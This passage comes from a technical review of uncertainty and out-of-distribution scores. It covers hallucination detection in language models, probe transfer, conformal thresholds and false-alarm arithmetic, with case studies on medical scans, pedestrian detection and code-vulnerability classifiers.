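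It is hard to tell how much geometric entropy contributed, because the comparison includes neither R̄ nor geometric entropy alone. The last two rows show no gain from adding geometric entropy to a different token score. The formula also limits its influence, since S̃ lies between 0 and 1 and can at most double the token score. An answer with a token score of −0.02 can reach only −0.04, so it would still look more certain than one at −0.05 with no geometric spread. GLU can therefore move a confident error above another answer in the uncertainty ranking only if their token scores are already fairly similar.

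The paper credits the gain to multiplication because adding the two parts gave an AUROC of only 0.621. But the printed formula for the sum adds S̃, which rises with uncertainty, to R̄, which falls with it, so the two partly cancel. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the result doesn't show that multiplication is better than a sum with matching signs.

### Mahalanobis distance on hallucination tests

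Agnimo and colleagues found much less value in distance. They used four tests:

- **PreciseWikiQA:** short factual questions based on Wikipedia.
- **LongWiki:** longer answers, which a language model checks claim by claim against Wikipedia.
- **NonExistentRefusal:** questions about invented things, where the model should reject the premise.
- **RAGTruth:** answers based on supplied documents, in which people marked every unsupported passage.

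With three models, this made 12 combinations. Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 of them. A more robust density estimate was among the five worst in seven.

There is strong evidence that Mahalanobis distance is a poor default on these tests, but its low rank doesn't necessarily mean that it performs below chance or contains no information. On PreciseWikiQA, the family of scores that includes Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC above 0.5, though that family also contains hybrid scores that use token probabilities. On RAGTruth, all families were closer to chance.

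The researchers suggest that distance fails because a hallucination comes from the same model as a correct answer and need not have unusual hidden states. An image classifier's mistakes can also look typical. The single Gaussian, the choice of layer and the choice of training examples may also contribute to the failure.

Sequence probability was a simple but strong baseline. Two more elaborate scores gave the best compromise between average performance and consistency. One checks whether likely alternative tokens would contradict the answer, and the other combines sequence probability with the similarity of sampled answers.

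No score was reliable everywhere. For a given model, the scores' rankings on different tests were only weakly correlated, with a mean Kendall correlation of 0.09 to 0.13. For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, the best predictor of hallucination was the number of tokens in the answer, with an AUROC of 0.75. Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of that model's answers and 85% of the longest fifth.

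These results do not directly contradict those of Medina and colleagues. Mahalanobis distance compares an answer with other answers, whereas geometric entropy measures variation within one answer. The two studies also use different datasets, and the low agreement between tests means that success on one is weak evidence of success on another. The three models in the hallucination study are small and date from 2023, because the human annotations in RAGTruth cover fixed answers from older models. Larger current models may behave differently.

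### Ensemble spread and reducible loss

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble is another possible signal, but it suits estimating reducible loss rather than detecting hallucination. Reducible loss is the part of a language model's average loss that a better model would remove. The rest comes from the unpredictability of the text, and no model can remove it.

Token entropy mixes reducible and irreducible uncertainty. If a story introduces a new character, many names are plausible, so even a perfect model would have high entropy at that point, although its reducible loss would be zero. Members of an ensemble that had all learned the right distribution would agree there, so their spread would also be zero.

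Separating the two kinds of uncertainty in this way requires a distribution over the model's parameters, which an ensemble approximates. Liang and colleagues point out that this approximation is difficult for large language models because they have a very large number of parameters, which are often inaccessible.

### How well probes transfer

Probes avoid the problem of choosing a formula, but what they learn may apply only to the questions they were trained on. Srey and colleagues divided their seven question sets into three types: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. They then tested probes on a new set of the same type and on sets of a different type. The figures are AUROCs for Qwen-3-8B:

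| Input to the probe | New set, same type | Different type |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.588 |

Internal variance consists of token entropy and two measures of how much the hidden state varies between layers. Probes using it did slightly worse than probes using the averaged hidden state on the type of question they were trained on, but much better on a different type. A raw hidden state gives a probe thousands of numbers, some of which may reflect the format of the question. A probe given a short summary has less room to learn such patterns. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

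A probe given only a single summary number mainly learns whether high values indicate correct or wrong answers, and this can differ between question sets. Probes trained on different sets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite order.

The harder test moved from short answers to open-ended text. Srey and colleagues asked models to write about 500 people, places, works and events, divided the text into individual claims, and used another language model to label each claim. The probes had seen only the seven original question sets. The figures below are mean AUROCs over eight subject areas:

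| Score | Correctness labels used | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | Yes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Probe on internal variance | Yes | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy | No | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The better probe did about as well as token entropy, which needs no training or labels. EigenScore was worse than semantic entropy on all three models, although both used five sampled answers per prompt.

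Labels from the new kind of text helped mainly with claims on the same subject. A probe on Qwen's last hidden state, trained on 256 claims from a collection of biographies, had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from that collection. It averaged 0.62 over the eight other areas, which included a second set of biographies. This was slightly above the 0.58 of the probe trained on the original question sets.

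A probe can use the hidden states of a different model from the one that wrote the text. When Qwen3-4B processed claims written by the larger Qwen3-8B, a probe on the smaller model's internal variance had a mean AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.68 for a probe on Qwen3-8B's own. Results varied with the pair of models and the features, but this suggests that a probe partly detects a signal of plausibility that language models share, rather than uncertainty specific to the model that wrote the claim.

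## Flagging unreliable inputs in practice

A system needs a rule to turn an uncertainty score into a decision about an input. The simplest rule accepts predictions whose score falls below a threshold and defers the rest, either by withholding an answer until more information arrives or by sending the input to a person. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, trained a classifier to label sentences in five languages as simple or complex. Withholding the most uncertain 10% of predictions raised macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight, from 0.81 to 0.85. They could identify that 10% because they had the whole test set, but a deployed system receives inputs one at a time and needs a threshold set in advance.

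### Setting a threshold without labels

A hospital can set the threshold using scans from the same scanners and patient groups as the training data. It scores each scan and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, so that 5% of these scans lie above it. The scans don't need diagnoses, but the hospital must know that they come from these sources. They should also be separate from the data used to fit the score. With a nearest-neighbour score, an image used for fitting is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so a threshold based on such images would be far too low.

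Conformal p-values make the percentile rule exact for small samples. If n familiar scans are held out for calibration, the p-value of a new scan is:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

With 99 calibration scans, two of which score at least as high as the new one, p is 3/100 = 0.03. A rule that flags every scan with p at or below 0.05 would flag the new scan. If the new scan is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This argument assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the score's distribution. The rule needs at least 19 calibration scans, because with n calibration scans p is at least 1/(n + 1).

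The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the rate for the one set a hospital has can be higher. With 99 calibration scans, about 9% of hospitals would have an actual false-alarm rate above 8%. With 999 scans, almost none would. Bates and colleagues also derive adjusted p-values that hold for a given calibration set with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but these sometimes catch fewer outliers.

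Even the adjusted guarantee covers only false alarms, and it holds only while familiar scans keep coming from the same distribution. A random score would satisfy the guarantee while flagging unfamiliar scans at the same 5% rate as familiar ones.

### Why a guaranteed error rate needs labels

The scores alone are not enough to calculate what share of accepted predictions is correct. Two hospitals could have identical scans, predictions and scores but different correct answers, so that doctors would confirm 99% of the accepted predictions at one and only 90% at the other.

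Checking a random sample of accepted predictions can put an upper limit on their error rate. If a doctor reviews 299 randomly chosen accepted predictions and finds no mistakes, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the doctor finds any mistakes, the hospital needs more reviews to support the same claim. The guarantee no longer holds if the data change.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

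Suppose 10,000 scans arrive and 1% of them are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 80% of these and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest produces:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged scans, about 14%, are actually unfamiliar. Reviewing all 575 would take about 48 hours, assuming five minutes per scan. Flagging reduces the share of unfamiliar scans among those accepted from 1% to 0.2%.

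The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common unfamiliar scans are. If 10% of scans were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 800 true flags and 450 false ones, so 64% would be correct. If only 1% were unfamiliar, getting half the flags right would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% with the same detection rate. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms usually means detecting fewer unfamiliar scans.

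A hospital that most wants to avoid wasted reviews can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m scans. It sorts their p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iα/m, and flags the first i scans. With α = 0.1, at most 10% of flags are false on average.

P-values that share a calibration set are slightly correlated, which breaks some standard tests. Fisher's method, which pools p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, should raise a false alarm 5% of the time at the usual setting. Bates and colleagues show that this rate approaches 20.5% when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set and both are large. They also prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average over calibration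 sets.

The procedure needs a much stronger detector, though. It can flag 80 of the 10,000 scans at α = 0.1 only if the 80th-smallest p-value is at most 80 × 0.1/10,000 = 0.0008. That takes at least 1,249 calibration scans, and the flagged scans must score higher than almost every familiar one, so a weak detector may flag nothing.

### Scans from other hospitals

González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures...*, trained a network to outline lung damage on 160 CT scans of Covid-19 patients. They then fitted one Gaussian to the encoder's features, without using the outlines, and measured Mahalanobis distance. They set each score's threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scans. The table gives the share of unfamiliar scans that each score accepted:

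| Unfamiliar scans | Softmax confidence | Monte Carlo dropout | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two other public collections | 84% | 79% | 4% |
| Familiar scans with artificial artefacts | 94% | 100% | 45% |
| One hospital's Covid-19 patients | 42% | 58% | 14% |
| The same hospital's patients without Covid-19 | 62% | 90% | 18% |
| Colon scans | 81% | 66% | 0% |

Distance was far better in every row, although it still accepted almost half of the scans with artefacts. Judging from the published error figures, the threshold flagged five of the 39 familiar test scans, or 13% instead of the intended 5%. Chance could explain part of the excess in so small a sample, but a threshold set on the same data used to fit the score tends to flag too many familiar scans.

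The distance measure also made two kinds of error that matter to a radiologist. It flagged some unfamiliar scans that the network had outlined well, and it accepted familiar scans that the network had outlined badly, for instance because the damaged areas were very small.

Later benchmarks cover more kinds of image. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods on 14 collections of tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. On unfamiliar images similar to the training data, softmax confidence and dropout both averaged an AUROC of 0.53, barely above guessing. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.72 and Mahalanobis distance 0.79.

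The surgical videos show how softmax confidence fails. When the classifier predicted a grasper, a common surgical instrument, its average confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic surgery, which had different instruments. The representations of the robotic frames clustered near the grasper class.

The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector of 2018 scored highest, at 0.96. Its layer weights again came from examples of the unfamiliar collections, so the figure overstates what a hospital could expect. The detector also relied on changes in image appearance, such as those from a different scanner. Its performance fell sharply when the cell type changed but the scanner and institution stayed the same.

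The choice of encoder explains some of the variation between studies. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) reused the tissue-slide benchmark with an unmodified general-purpose vision network. On slides from new scanners, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.91 with this network, compared with 0.58 with the network that Gutbrod and colleagues had trained to classify the cells. Training on the cells may have removed much of the information about the scanner. A general encoder keeps that information, but the distance measure then flags scanner changes whether or not they affect the classifier.

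MaRS itself needs no class labels:

1. Train a small network, an autoencoder, to compress the representations of familiar images and reconstruct them.
2. Subtract each reconstruction from the original vector to get a residual, and compute the covariance of the residuals.
3. For a new image, compute the Mahalanobis length of its residual, and flag the image if this exceeds the 95th percentile for held-out familiar images.

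The plain length of the residual counts all directions equally, whereas the Mahalanobis length gives more weight to directions in which residuals from familiar inputs vary little. In a test on tissue slides, Di Salvo and colleagues found that unfamiliar images stood out most in those directions.

Averaged over five tests, MaRS had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.853 for Mahalanobis++ (which uses class labels), 0.838 for nearest neighbours and 0.558 for softmax confidence. MaRS separated children's chest X-rays from adults' with an AUROC of 0.94, but its AUROC was only 0.59 when separating one broad group of skin lesions from another.

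Dropout sometimes works on medical images. In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, the mutual information between dropout passes perfectly separated familiar from unfamiliar prostate MRI scans. One result like this doesn't outweigh the benchmarks, but it is a reason to test methods that need less computation on local data before rejecting them.

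### Rulers, annotations and wrong diagnoses

Finding unusual scans is only part of the job, since a hospital also wants to catch wrong diagnoses. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, measured both. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images with and without these artefacts. The figures are AUROCs for a ResNet-18:

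| Images | Score | Detecting the artefact | Detecting wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | MSP | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| Skin | Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 |
| Breast | MSP | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Breast | Mahalanobis distance | 0.771 | 0.527 |

Distance was much better at finding artefacts, while MSP was better at finding mistakes, as it usually was on ImageNet. To see the artefacts' effect, the researchers edited them out of all 478 affected images and ran the network again. In some cases a ruler had made the network more confident. In others the diagnosis was correct only with the ruler present. Filtering by MSP increased the share of these cases among the accepted images with artefacts, so counting them as successes overstates how trustworthy MSP is.

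Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend applying two thresholds in sequence, first rejecting images that are too far from the training data and then rejecting those with low confidence. This let fewer images with artefacts through and made the remaining diagnoses more accurate, but it also deferred many more cases. Each threshold alone rejected a quarter of familiar images, so together they would reject about 44% if the two scores were unrelated. A hospital would probably need looser thresholds.

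A detector can also depend on the output of the model it checks. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes one that examines features around the tumour a network has outlined, so it has nothing to examine if the network doesn't outline a tumour. The paper therefore presents the detector as a screening component, not a safety guarantee.

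### People missed by an object detector

An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in a photograph. If it misses a pedestrian, it draws no box, so there is no low-confidence prediction to flag. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch built a monitor for these misses in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026). They ran YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on about 64,000 photographs from the COCO collection and labelled each one unsafe if the detector had missed anybody.

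The monitor, KGFP, compares the detector's internal features with the representation of the same photograph in DINO, the self-supervised encoder. Two small networks each turn one of these into a vector of 64 numbers. Training makes the two vectors point in the same direction for safe photographs and in different directions for unsafe ones. Unrelated vectors in 64 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so an input that either network processes unreliably should trigger a warning by default.

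Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs and kept it for six collections of unusual ones, such as sketches, tattoos and bad weather. The figures are the share of people the detector found in the photographs that each monitor accepted:

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of the six collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
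| Nearest-neighbour distance | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Classifier on DINO features alone | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

Distance barely helped on ordinary photographs. Many of them contain people who are small or partly hidden, so a photograph can contain a missed person without being unusual. KGFP's comparison of the two representations seems to be useful in itself, because KGFP gained much more than the classifier on DINO features, although both were trained on labelled failures.

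The benefit was smaller on unusual images. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary photographs and new visual domains, but the average for the new domains in its results is 34.2%. Nearest-neighbour distance was slightly better than KGFP on handmade objects and clearly better on sketches.

KGFP rejects images in which the detector has probably missed someone, but it doesn't locate that person. It therefore improves safety only if the vehicle or machine has a safe response, such as slowing down or asking an operator. It also requires running a second large network on every image, and the researchers had not yet measured the resulting delay.

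### Code far from the training examples

In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) asked whether a classifier of software flaws becomes less accurate as code gets less familiar. Their data consist of 8,065 vulnerable C and C++ code samples, each paired with its repaired version. The two versions are nearly identical, so the task is hard. After fine-tuning, CodeBERT, a language model for code, classified 61.4% of the test samples correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

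One study sorted 1,690 test samples into ten equal groups by their distance to the nearest training example, measured in an early layer of the network. From the nearest group to the farthest, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 47.9%, and the share of repaired samples that the classifier wrongly called vulnerable rose from 16.7% to 63.1%.

Yet distance ranked individual errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.593, because much of the fall in accuracy happens right after the nearest group. Accuracy over the nearest three groups was 71.6%, which implies only about 66% in the second and third. Distance is therefore little help in predicting errors among the many samples between the nearest and farthest groups. Accepting only the nearest three groups would defer 70% of the code and still leave more than a quarter of the accepted answers wrong.

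Distance also detected some kinds of change better than it predicted their effect on accuracy. Code from 2024, later than the training data, lay farthest away, but accuracy was higher on it (57.4%) than on code from unfamiliar projects (51.7%), which lay closer. Accuracy also differed between types of flaw with similar average distances, from 72.2% for writes outside a memory buffer to 54.2% for uses of memory already released.

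The labels of nearby training examples helped identify false alarms. For each repaired sample, the researchers compared its distance to vulnerable examples with its distance to repaired ones. The false-alarm rate was 9.4% in the tenth of samples that were relatively closest to repaired examples and 58.8% in the tenth relatively closest to vulnerable ones.

Distances from CodeBERT were also somewhat useful for flagging unreliable inputs to a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest group to 53.9% in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%, so someone monitoring confidence alone would hardly have noticed the drop. However, the distances were weak at flagging single samples, with an AUROC of 0.556.

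### From test datasets to systems in use

All the results in these applications come from test datasets rather than from detectors in use at hospitals, in vehicles or at software companies. The hospital cohort of González and colleagues is the closest to real use because its scans came from patients, but the researchers collected and analysed them retrospectively. These tests can't show whether staff act on the flags or start to ignore them after hundreds of false alarms. They also use mostly naturally occurring inputs or simple artificial changes, whereas inputs designed with knowledge of a detector can defeat it.

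A fixed test set also can't show how well a threshold will work over time. González and colleagues note that even a model trained on a hospital's own data can become unreliable through drift, the gradual change in equipment and patients. If a new scanner pushed 20% of familiar scans over the threshold in the earlier example, false flags would rise from 495 to 1,980, and only 4% of all flags would be correct.

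The share of flagged inputs is an early warning that needs no labels. If a hospital processes 1,000 familiar scans a week and the true false-alarm rate is 5%, it should see about 50 flags a week, usually between 36 and 64. A week with 100 flags almost certainly means that something has changed, but not necessarily that the predictions have become worse, as the well-outlined but unfamiliar lung scans showed. Predictions can also become wrong while the flag rate stays steady, for example when doctors revise the definition of a disease but the scans look the same.

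The hospital therefore has to check some of the network's predictions for the new scanner before deciding what to do. If they are still good, it can add those scans to the reference set and recompute the threshold on other scans from the same mix. If they are bad, the network needs retraining, and adding the scans to the reference set would only stop similar scans from being flagged.

Adding every accepted scan automatically has a similar effect over time, because the 20 unfamiliar scans that the detector missed would make others like them look familiar. Unfamiliar scans in the calibration set are also harmful. If they make up 50 of 1,000 calibration scans and have the highest scores, the 95th percentile falls just below them. The detector will then raise almost no false alarms but miss many unfamiliar scans.

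The reference set is easy to change with nearest-neighbour distance, because staff can add or delete single vectors. A Gaussian is more compact. The detector in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) keeps only a mean and a covariance from its reference hospital, so another hospital can use it without receiving any patient's images. But a single Gaussian fitted to scans from two very different scanners treats the empty region between the two groups as typical, as in the earlier example of classes A and B in the two-class plane.

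Replacing the encoder invalidates either kind of reference set, because the new encoder maps the same image to a different vector. Someone then has to run the reference images through the new encoder and set the threshold again, which is possible only if the images still exist.
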